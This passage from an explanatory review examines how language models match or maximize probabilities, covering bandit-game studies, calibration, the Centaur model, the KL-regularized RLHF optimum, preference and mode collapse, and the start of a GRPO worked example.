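Zhang and colleagues separate random exploration from directed exploration, which means choosing an option because little is known about it. In the two-option game, reasoning raised directed exploration to human levels or beyond. In the drifting game, the models tended to avoid uncertain options even when they reasoned. They varied their choices more than people did, but not to find out what had changed.

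Li and colleagues' third task also involved change, yet four of their five models beat people at it. Players sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning. They were told "correct" or "incorrect" after every card, so a player who kept using the old rule soon learned that it no longer worked. In the drifting game, a player who ignores an option gets no sign when it becomes the best one. This difference may explain why the models coped with one kind of change and not the other, although only two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were tested in both studies, and the groups of people were different.

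### Failing to learn and failing to choose

A model may choose a worse option because it hasn't learned which one is better, or because it has learned this but doesn't choose accordingly. Only the second is a failure to maximize. Most bandit studies can't distinguish the two, because each choice both earns a reward and provides information.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, designed a game in which one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the other three do so 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the 90% button. Some buttons are unavailable in each round. Only the player's answer counts, so the presses are just for gathering evidence.

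The researchers compared each player's success rate with two benchmarks. The first kept the player's evidence but replaced the final answer with the button most likely to be biased, so any improvement measures how badly the player used the evidence. The second also replaced the player's button presses with those of a program trained to gather evidence well. For example, if a model succeeds in 40% of games and the benchmarks succeed in 60% and 70%, the model loses 20 percentage points by using evidence poorly and 10 by gathering it poorly.

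People succeeded in about 61% of games, as did GPT-5 mini, the best model. The models differed mainly in how well they used evidence. The loss from using evidence poorly had a correlation of −0.99 with overall success, compared with −0.47 for the loss from gathering it poorly. Reasoning mostly improved how models used evidence, and some reasoning models used it better than people did. Models with little or no reasoning hardly improved in longer games, so they made little use of the extra evidence.

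Poor use of evidence can still mean either a wrong belief or a failure to follow a correct one. Guiomar and colleagues therefore fitted a model with separate terms for memory, for favourite buttons, and for how firmly the final answer follows the evidence. If memory is perfect and there are no favourites, the probability of naming button i is

pᵢ^κ / (p₁^κ + p₂^κ + p₃^κ + p₄^κ),

where pᵢ is the probability, given the evidence, that button i is the biased one. The exponent κ works like the inverse of a sampling temperature. Suppose a player has pressed only button A, three times, and seen red each time. The probability that A is biased is then 66%. At κ = 0, the player names A 25% of the time, which is random choice. At κ = 1, the player names it 66% of the time and so matches the probability. At κ = 3, the figure is 99%, and as κ grows further the player maximizes.

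The best models had near-perfect memory and a κ far above 1, so they maximized based on what they had learned. Mid-ranked models had a κ closer to 1, and the weakest models had a κ approaching 0. In most of the reasoning models, more reasoning improved memory, weakened the preference for favourite options and raised κ. This fits Foster's finding that reasoning makes choices more deterministic, which helps when one answer is best but hurts when the model is told to mix its answers.

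A κ near 1 doesn't prove that a model draws its answers in proportion to its beliefs. A model that usually picks the most likely button but sometimes misreads the record could produce a similar fit, so the weaker models' mixed choices may come from error as much as from matching.

Gathering evidence remained harder for the models. The best of them came close to the lower three-quarters of people, but the top quarter of people chose much more informative buttons. Models that were fine-tuned on large collections of human decisions but did not reason before answering behaved less like people on this task than the best reasoning models did.

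## What does pretraining teach a model to match?

Developers pretrain language models with log loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match frequencies. In text, these are the frequencies with which writers continue a passage in different ways, and they correspond to the payoff frequencies in the button game. If 70% of writers continue an opening one way, the average loss is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 0.7. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the target as the relative frequency of a sequence of words among all passages of its length, and points out that high probability therefore means "typical, not correct".

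### One question, several frequencies

Suppose that we compare what people write about the capital of Australia with what they answer in a survey. The figures here are invented.

| What we count | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | 0% |
| Survey of passers-by | 60% | 40% |
| Texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" | 95% | 5% |
| Texts that begin "I always thought the capital of Australia was" | 20% | 80% |

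A perfectly pretrained model would give Canberra a probability of 0.95 after the first opening and 0.2 after the second. It would not reproduce the survey results, because the people who write about Australia's capital are not a random sample of the public, and many of them look it up first.

Good choices can differ from all of these. In the 300-trial game of Feher da Silva and colleagues, the best policy was to press the better button every time, but players ended up pressing it 77% of the time. A model pretrained on transcripts of those late trials would give that button an average probability of 0.77. If the training text also included textbooks that explain the game, then in contexts that looked like a textbook, the model would recommend pressing the better button every time.

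### How the context changes the target

The context is everything that comes before the next token, including the user's prompt. It carries clues about who is writing, and the model's best prediction averages over the possible writers:

P(answer | context) = Σ P(writer | context) × P(answer | writer, context).

Suppose experts write 20% of the passages on some medical question and get it right 95% of the time, while everyone else gets it right 60% of the time. If the prompt gives no clue about the writer, the right answer has a probability of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.67. If the prompt contains a technical term that experts use ten times as often as other people, the chance that the writer is an expert rises to 71%, and the probability of the right answer rises to 0.85.

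A prompt that implies an expert is writing can therefore improve a base model's answers without adding any medical information, while one that implies a confused writer, or a particular person with a mistaken view, can make them worse. In both cases the model is still matching, so given the expert prompt it would also copy the errors of experts and of anyone who merely writes like one.

### Why the match is imperfect

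Beyond a few tokens, almost every context is rare or unique, so the model has no frequency to copy and must generalize from similar contexts. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that models do this less well when many continuations are plausible. The paper analyses a simplified output layer in which each context has k equally likely next tokens, and finds that the number of contexts the layer can store is proportional to 1/k. Late in training, the remaining error is also about ten times as large for a context with ten possible next tokens as for a context with one.

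They then trained a small network on text generated from known word frequencies, so they could compare its probabilities with the true ones. Among contexts that appeared equally often in the training data, the network made larger errors where more next words were plausible. It consistently gave some probability to words that never occurred in a given context, which made its output more varied than the text it had learned from. Zucchet and colleagues found the same link between ambiguity and error in a base model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For that model, they had to use a larger model's predictions in place of the true frequencies.

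Comparisons with people also show that models spread probability too widely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares people's completions of 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of base models tested at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. At least 100 people completed each sentence. The best-fitting model assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75% of people gave. Larger models generally ranked the answers in an order closer to people's.

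Some of this gap could reflect a difference in targets, since a story might continue with "new" where a person finishing the sentence would type "hive". But most of the gap remained when Jacobs and Grobol counted only the words that people had given. Nair and Oh (2026) point out in *Clozing the Gap* that the human data are also coarse. A hundred answers cannot distinguish a one-in-a-thousand word from one that nobody would use. But for a word that 75% of people give, the standard error is only about 4 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

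Some prompts have few counterparts in the training text. For example, people seldom write down a fair draw from stated odds. In tests by Jang and colleagues, base models missed the target by about 0.2 on average, and by more on both five-option tasks. Some models did better at generating random numbers. One base model that Ansari tested was only 0.063 from uniform, although base models generally gave the first and last numbers in the range too rarely.

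A sampling temperature below 1 can undo a good match too, because it shifts probability towards the likelier continuations. It also reduces the excess probability that the model gives to implausible words, so it can improve the text while making the frequencies less accurate.

### When a base model's confidence matches its accuracy

If most of the text that answers trivia questions answers them correctly, log loss rewards a model for having well-calibrated probabilities of being correct on such questions, even though the model is learning what is typical.

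Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied this for whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. A calibrated model's most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%.

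Suppose a model is 70% confident in its top answer to each of a set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. If we count only whether the top answer is right, its average log loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model's confidence matches its accuracy perfectly exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

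The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. To make Paris less likely, it has to lower the probability of every opening that leads to Paris, starting with the first token. This is feasible for a short factual answer, but when a model works through a mathematics problem step by step, the final answer may depend on reasoning it has not yet written.

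More than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics supported this account. The models had between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters, and each prompt began with five sample questions and answers. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. When base models reasoned first, they were underconfident on mathematics. On the easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the replies.

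In another test, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict a base model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Where this was easy, the model tended to be well calibrated. The evidence for the whole account is therefore good, but the middle step, that pretraining leaves no easy improvements unused, is still an assumption. The account also requires the test questions to resemble a reasonable share of the training text. It does not predict calibration on a topic where most writers repeat the same mistake.

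A calibrated base model sampled at a temperature of 1 behaves like a probability matcher. When it gives its top answer a 70% probability, a single reply is right at most 58% of the time, which is the matcher's score in the 70/30 button game. A user who samples many replies and takes the most common one can raise this to 70%, the accuracy of a maximizer.

### Centaur, a model trained to imitate choices

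Ordinary text contains few complete records of people making choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) assembled such records into a dataset called Psych-101 and trained a model called Centaur to imitate them. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including many bandit games. Each record describes the experiment in words, trial by trial, and marks the participant's choices.

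Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by training a small set of added parameters, 0.15% as many as in the original model. They applied log loss only to the human choices, so the model did not also learn to write the instructions. The loss is lowest when Centaur gives each option a probability equal to the share of people who would choose it, given the task and the person's earlier choices.

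They held back 10% of participants for testing and also tried Centaur on experiments that differed from those in its training data. The table gives the average log loss per response (lower is better).

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
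| A bandit game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | Not tested |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama. No model could bring the loss to zero if people's choices are partly random.

The specialized models had a disadvantage, however. According to the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, each used a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person. Centaur could adapt to individuals by reading their earlier choices.

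### Can Centaur play like a person?

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than playing a whole game as a person would. Suppose someone sticks with one button for 50 trials, then switches when the odds reverse. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is wrong only around the switch, but a program that uses this rule to play the game never switches.

Binz and colleagues therefore let Centaur play using its own earlier choices. In a two-option bandit game, it averaged 54.1 points, and people averaged 52.8. In another task, some people plan ahead and others mainly repeat whatever was rewarded. Separate runs of Centaur showed both strategies and mixtures of the two, so it had learned the variety among people as well as their average.

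*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports less human-like results. In a game whose odds reversed after 50 trials, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. In the bandit game that Binz and colleagues used, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. An average score can evidently look human even when the choices behind it do not. The reversal result is weaker evidence about people, because Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with a simulated learner.

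Researchers also dispute which information Centaur uses. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialized models on all four. When they removed everything except the earlier choices, Centaur predicted better on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the choices. But ignoring the false order is reasonable for a model trained to predict people, since the record in the prompt showed that participants had not followed it.

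In a broader test, reported in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the prompts in 27 experiments. On a scale where 1 is performance with the full prompt and 0 is chance, eight of the models averaged 0.84 without instructions. The average fell to −0.12 when vague placeholders such as "some points" also replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received. It was −0.26 when the prompt contained only the earlier choices and a brief description of the options. The models clearly used the content of each trial. But the scores below chance suggest that the unfamiliar prompts misled them, so a model trained on choices alone might do better.

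The imitation is much less reliable outside the training experiments. All 14 models that Oh and Gobet trained predicted new participants in those experiments better than the best base model did, but only three of them also beat it on 18 new experiments.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects instead that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. The objection matters for psychology, but a model can match the frequencies of human choices without reproducing the process behind them.

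### Chat models expect people to maximize

Ordinary chat models make a different error when they predict people's choices. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five chat models to predict choices between gambles, such as a sure $5 or a 50% chance of $12. The researchers compared the predictions with people's choices on 9,831 problems, and with a rule that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff.

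People's choices correlated with that rule at 0.48. When GPT-4 Turbo answered immediately, its predictions correlated at 0.41 with the rule and 0.60 with people's choices. When it reasoned first, the correlations rose to 0.93 with the rule but only 0.64 with people's choices. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to human choices when it was asked what monkeys would choose than when it was asked what humans would choose.

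When the models used reasoning, the researchers collected only one prediction per problem, and a single prediction cannot reproduce a 60/40 split among people. This doesn't explain the whole result, because the models still leaned strongly toward the rule when asked what percentage of people would choose each gamble.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may be partly responsible, because editing removes mistakes from books and articles. People also tend to assume that others act rationally, so their explanations may make behaviour look more rational than it was.

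But these were all chat models, so the study can't separate the effect of the text from that of later training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on Psych-201, a larger collection of psychology experiments. Post-training consistently made models worse at predicting people's responses, and the gap was wider in newer generations, even though the base models were improving. The tendency to predict rational choices may therefore come at least partly from post-training.

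## What does training on human preferences change?

Pretraining teaches a model to match what people write, while preference training rewards the answers people choose when they compare several. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) separates the two by training models only on human-written responses and giving extra weight to the ones people preferred. In all four settings, the extra weight made models favour preferred responses over rejected ones more strongly, but it also raised their log loss on new human responses, meaning they matched human writing less well. Shuffling the same weights at random raised the loss at least as much and did less to make models favour preferred responses. Some of the increase in loss therefore comes from weighting responses unequally, regardless of which ones get more weight.

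### Turning choices into rewards

In RLHF, developers usually fit the reward model to people's choices by assuming the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the answers' rewards. Only the gap between the rewards matters. If 60% of people prefer A, the gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

The gap reflects how often people choose A, not how strongly they prefer it. A 60/40 split could come from two groups with firm tastes, or from raters who all find the choice difficult. Disagreement is common. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites an agreement rate of 72% between raters in one well-known RLHF project. If every comparison had the same split and raters chose independently, that rate would imply a split of about 83/17.

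A model that maximizes this reward always gives A, even if only 51% of people prefer it. This can be the right policy when each user comes from the same population as the raters and sees one answer. If 60% of people prefer A, always giving A pleases 60% of users, while giving A 60% of the time pleases only 52%, just as matching does worse than maximizing in the button game. But if the answers are meant to represent what people think, they leave out the view of the 40% who prefer B.

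### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers rarely maximize the reward alone, because a model can find text that scores well but reads badly. They add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Training then maximizes

expected reward − β × Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the trained model's probability of answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference policy's. The sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical.

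To find the best policy, suppose that training moves a tiny amount of probability from B to A. The expected reward rises in proportion to r_A − r_B. The penalty rises in proportion to

β × [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))].

At the optimum these two must be equal, since otherwise a further move in one direction would help. Rearranging gives

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

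The same relation holds for every pair of answers, so π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

With a 60/40 preference, training therefore multiplies the reference odds of A by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often the best policy gives A.

| Reference policy's probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 99% |
| 30% | 39% | 49% | 96% |
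| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 37% |

The policy matches the raters in only one cell, where the reference is even and β is 1. With a 70/30 reference and the same β, it gives A 78% of the time, because the formula combines the reference's probabilities with the raters' preferences. At β = 0.1, the penalty is so small that the policy nearly maximizes. Moving from the 70/30 reference to always giving A raises expected reward by 0.12, while the penalty for doing so is 0.36 at β = 1 but only 0.036 at β = 0.1.

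The same algebra covers DPO, which fits a policy of exactly this form directly to the comparisons.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior belief about what text should look like, the reward is evidence, and the trained model is the updated belief. On this view, the KL penalty is essential to the target because it keeps the model fluent and varied. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text, which Korbak and colleagues argue nobody would want even if the reward were perfect.

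A commenter on the Alignment Forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, calls penalizing a model for moving away from its original distribution a hack, and would rather state what people want and optimize that. For instance, if a user will make several attempts at a problem, the model should be rewarded for solving it given that the earlier attempts failed. A model trained on that reward would vary its answers without that penalty. But a rater who compares two single answers cannot record that the tenth copy of a good joke is worth less than the first.

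### Preference collapse and a repair

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) objects that the reference policy's bias survives training. In the last row of the table, 60% of people prefer A, but at β = 1 the best policy gives it only 1.5% of the time. If the reference never gives A, no reward can make the trained model give it. The extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, can be the opposite of maximizing, since the model may concentrate on the answer that raters like less. A perfect reward model doesn't prevent this, and neither does replacing KL with other divergences of the same general type.

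Xiao and colleagues took pairs of replies to the same prompt and calculated how two reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, divided probability between the two replies. One reply usually had nearly all of it, while the reward models' preferences were much less lopsided. Length may explain this, since a reply with ten extra tokens is about a thousand times less likely if each token has a probability of about one half. But these are probabilities of exact wordings, and a model can express the same opinion in many ways, so a lopsided pair doesn't show that the model has abandoned a minority view.

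Xiao and colleagues fix this by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1. The best policy is then proportional to e^(r(y)), so if people prefer one answer to another 60/40, the policy produces the two answers in a 60/40 ratio, regardless of the reference policy. They prove that no other bonus works for all rewards, apart from adding terms that don't affect the optimum.

This version produced barely readable text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. The formula gives every string some probability, and almost all strings are nonsense. Suppose one sensible answer has a reward of 10 and every other string has a reward of 0. The sensible answer is 22,000 times as likely as any other string, but OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so nonsense would make up about 70% of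 replies even if they were only one token long.

The working version applies the entropy bonus only to text that is reasonably likely under the reference policy and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. Xiao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each model's split between two replies was from the reward model's split. With β = 1, this version reduced the distance from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (about 30%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (about 41%). At β = 0.1, the largest reduction for Llama was only 13%.

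The repaired models are still far from matching, and the match was measured against the reward model's preferences rather than new choices by people. Llama's replies also became less varied by the paper's measure, entropy, which fell from 1.05 under ordinary RLHF to 0.79. Their average length grew from 108 tokens to 254.

### Why the usual target is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that narrow answers, which researchers often blame on faulty training, often score best under the training objective itself. If so, a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to that narrow target.

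One reason is the exponential in the formula. At β = 0.001, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by 22,000 if the first scores just 0.01 higher. This is maximizing if the difference in reward is real. But a reward model fitted to noisy choices can easily be wrong by 0.01, and then the trained model concentrates on an answer that is no better than the others. An entropy bonus with the same small weight has the same effect.

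The other reason is that training doesn't change the odds between equally rewarded answers. If the reference policy gives two equally good jokes in the ratio 90/10, the best policy does too, whatever the value of β. Ties like this are especially common when a program marks answers as either right or wrong. The objective doesn't create the favourite in a tie, since a reference policy that gave both answers equally often would lead to an even result.

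As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. In the 90/10 example with β = 0.1, adding 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, to the rarer joke's reward makes the two jokes equally likely. On their project page, they report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

This remedy has a different aim from Xiao and colleagues' repair. If 60% of people prefer one joke but both count as good, the remedy makes the model produce each joke half the time. That suits a user who wants variety, but not one who wants to know what people like.

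### Do raters favour typical text?

Raters may also prefer the kinds of answers that the reference policy already favours. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper mainly about a prompting method for getting more varied answers, call this typicality bias. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so two answers of equal merit may not get equal ratings. They write the reward as

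r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y),

where α is the strength of the bias, and leave out only a noise term. Putting this into the formula for the best policy raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Among answers of equal true merit, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature, so the reference policy's favourite gains at the expense of the rest.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

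With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, which would turn a 70/30 split into more than 99/1. But Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the bias depends on the average per token, its effect on a 100-token answer is a hundred times weaker, so the power is about 1.06 and the 70/30 split becomes only 71/29. The bias could matter a great deal for a one-word answer but much less for a story.

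Two equally correct answers may not be equally good. The more typical one may also be clearer or better organized, so a rater who marks it as more helpful may be right. A model that favours it would then be maximizing what the rater wants. The bias toward typical answers produces collapse only when typicality decides between answers that are otherwise equally good.

### Tests with stated odds

The argument about merit doesn't arise for tasks with a known correct distribution. Jang and colleagues gave models five such tasks: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and two uneven choices among five options. They tested OLMo-2, a model whose developers released a copy from every training stage. The table shows the average total variation distance from the requested odds.

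| OLMo-2 version | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After outcome-based reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Preference training (DPO) accounts for 0.090 of the total rise of 0.206, and supervised fine-tuning accounts for 0.085. A model that always gave one of the most likely answers would average 0.54, so the final version is most of the way to giving the same answer every time.

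The average distance also rose from the base model to the finished one in other families, from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. On all five tasks, Qwen2.5's distance was exactly that of a model that always gives the same answer, one of the most likely. This is collapse, because the model was instructed to give a mixture of answers, and on the coin and the uniform choice all the answers were equally likely.

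In one task, the tuned Mistral mostly chose unlikely options. Options 1 and 5 each had a probability of 40%, options 2 and 4 had 10% each, and option 3 had none. A model that always answered 1 would be 0.6 from the target, but Jang and colleagues measured 0.73 for Mistral, which is possible only if at least 73% of its answers were 2, 3 or 4. Llama unexpectedly improved with tuning. Its base model missed the 70/30 target by 0.15, but the tuned model came within 0.02.

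Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of tuning directly. They took the difference between a tuned model's parameters and its base model's, then added different fractions of that difference to the base model, keeping the prompt the same. For OLMo-2's supervised stage, the distance rose from 0.236 with none of the difference added to 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125%. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 0.198, 0.459 and 0.519.

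This is good evidence that the change in parameters causes the collapse, because nothing else differed. But it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the OLMo-2 update includes none and the Qwen2.5 update combines every stage. Qwen2.5 scored 0.459 here and 0.540 in the main comparison, so the chat format may add to the effect.

More training does not necessarily have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained from the same base model on trillions more tokens, but with no instruction data. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

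### Favourite numbers

Ansari found a similar effect in exact measurements of random-number requests. He compared 15 base models with their tuned versions, and tuning made the distribution less uniform in every pair. The largest change he highlights is in Google's Gemma 3 4B. When the models were asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version's distribution was 0.135 from uniform. The tuned version's was 0.966 away, almost the maximum possible, with a probability for 17 that rounds to 1.

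The tuned models were more alike in the kinds of numbers they favoured or avoided than in their single favourite number. Leaving aside the ends of the range, base models chose round numbers such as 10 and 20 about as often as others, while tuned models almost never chose them. Base models chose the first and last numbers too rarely, and tuned models almost never did. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, tuned models typically gave odd numbers about twice the probability of even ones, even after Ansari excluded multiples of 5 and each model's favourite. But no single number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tests on ranges above 10. Tuning made 17 more likely in ten pairs of base and tuned models and less likely in five.

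*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports more continuity across families. In one test of random choices, a favourite answer identified in one family's base model predicted the answer that another family's tuned model settled on. This fits the formula for the best policy if both reference policies learned the same slight preference from similar text. Ansari's results suggest that such a preference often doesn't determine which answer the tuned model settles on.

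People also have favourite numbers. Ansari cites surveys in which 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit. But when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of its answers. Copying people would not produce such a strong preference. When they asked for a number from 1 to 100 and told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of its answers.

This collapse fails the request, but it might still maximize the reward. A rater who sees 17 next to 50 may think 17 looks more random and prefer it every time. A model trained on such choices would get the most reward by always giving 17, because each comparison covers only one conversation. Neither study tested whether raters have this preference, so this is only a possible explanation.

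### Which stage is to blame?

An early forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept choosing 97 when asked for a random number, and linked this to RLHF. OpenAI later revealed that it had trained that model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, not by RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, then tested the same prompt on text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and found that it did not keep choosing 97. Across several prompts, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the two tuned models.

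Conjecture suggested that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its varied starting point, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. This argument holds only if the reference policy is varied and the penalty's weight, β, is large enough. At β = 0.1, the best policy turns a 50/50 split in the reference policy into 98/2.

One commenter replied that text-davinci-003's poems were strikingly alike and that next-token probabilities could miss this. A model may have many ways to continue each sentence and still end every story with a wedding. Conjecture's author agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences, because supervised training on highly rated samples uses people's ratings too.

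Supervised fine-tuning alone can narrow a model's outputs. Mistral's developers say they tuned it with supervised learning and no RLHF, yet in Jang and colleagues' tests, the gap between tuned and base models was larger for Mistral than for Llama. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found that supervised fine-tuning made models more likely to solve a reasoning problem in a single attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Later reinforcement learning didn't reverse that decline.

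Preference training usually narrows a model's outputs further. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures variety by how improbable each new reply is under a model given the earlier ones. In OLMo-2-7B, variety fell at every stage, including DPO. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares two kinds of preference training using the effective number of continuations open to a model at each step. This number was 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning. DPO lowered it to 2.17, and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in classic RLHF, lowered it to 2.19. Similar results are expected because the two methods have the same optimum.

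The most detailed comparison suggests that the training data affect the variety of a model's replies more than the type of training stage does. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3 through the same three training stages. On 15 tasks, they measured how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning. The figures below show the change in variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

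| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Outcome-based RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version's supervised data came from just two other models, which may explain the sharp early loss of variety that left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct version started its supervised stage from the narrowed Think model but used data from more sources, and it regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. So supervised training can increase a model's variety as well as reduce it. But the two versions differed in more than their data, so the study shows an association, not a clean causal effect.

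Some of the lost variety came from the base model's many wrong answers, which a maximizer should drop. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among correct answers separately. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained when they counted just the correct programs, so most of it came from removing errors. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the loss was collapse, meaning the models had stopped giving some of the acceptable answers.

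In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) asked what supervised fine-tuning does when its data are as varied as people are. They measured variety by the chance that two replies to the same prompt are the same. With a small dataset, random error tends to raise this chance. If the true split is 50/50 and a model learns either 60/40 or 40/60, two of its replies will be the same 52% of the time instead of 50%. But if a model starts out too varied, its replies can be the same too rarely, so supervised training has no built-in bias toward collapse.

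Researchers fine-tuned four chat models on answers to three large public surveys. Before fine-tuning, replies from three of the models typically matched each other 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's answers did. With enough data, all four models came close to the human level. On programming problems, where the measure was how similar the replies' code was, some models started above the human level and others below it, and they all moved toward it.

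Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the error in this chance is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. At a divergence of 0.01, for example, the error is at most 10 percentage points. Log loss is lowest when the model matches people, so supervised training with enough representative data can remove the narrowing. Preference training has no such guarantee. With an even reference and β = 0.1, the best policy for a 60/40 preference is 98/2, however many comparisons are collected.

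## What does training on right and wrong answers change?

Raters may prefer one good answer to another, but a program that checks answers usually gives every right answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. A maximizer should therefore stop giving wrong answers, but it gains no reward by favouring one right answer over another. In practice, outcome-based reinforcement learning tends to raise accuracy but also to leave the model giving one right answer more often than the others.

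### GRPO on one question

The most common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes GRPO as a variant of PPO.

Suppose the prompt asks for one solution of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Both 2 and 3 are right. Before this training, the model answers 2 half the time, 3 on 30% of tries, and something wrong on the other 20%. GRPO then works as follows:

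1. The model writes a group of replies to the same question. Say there are ten, of which five answer 2, three answer 3 and two are wrong.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives eight rewards of 1 and two of 0. Their mean is 0.8 and their standard deviation is 0.4.
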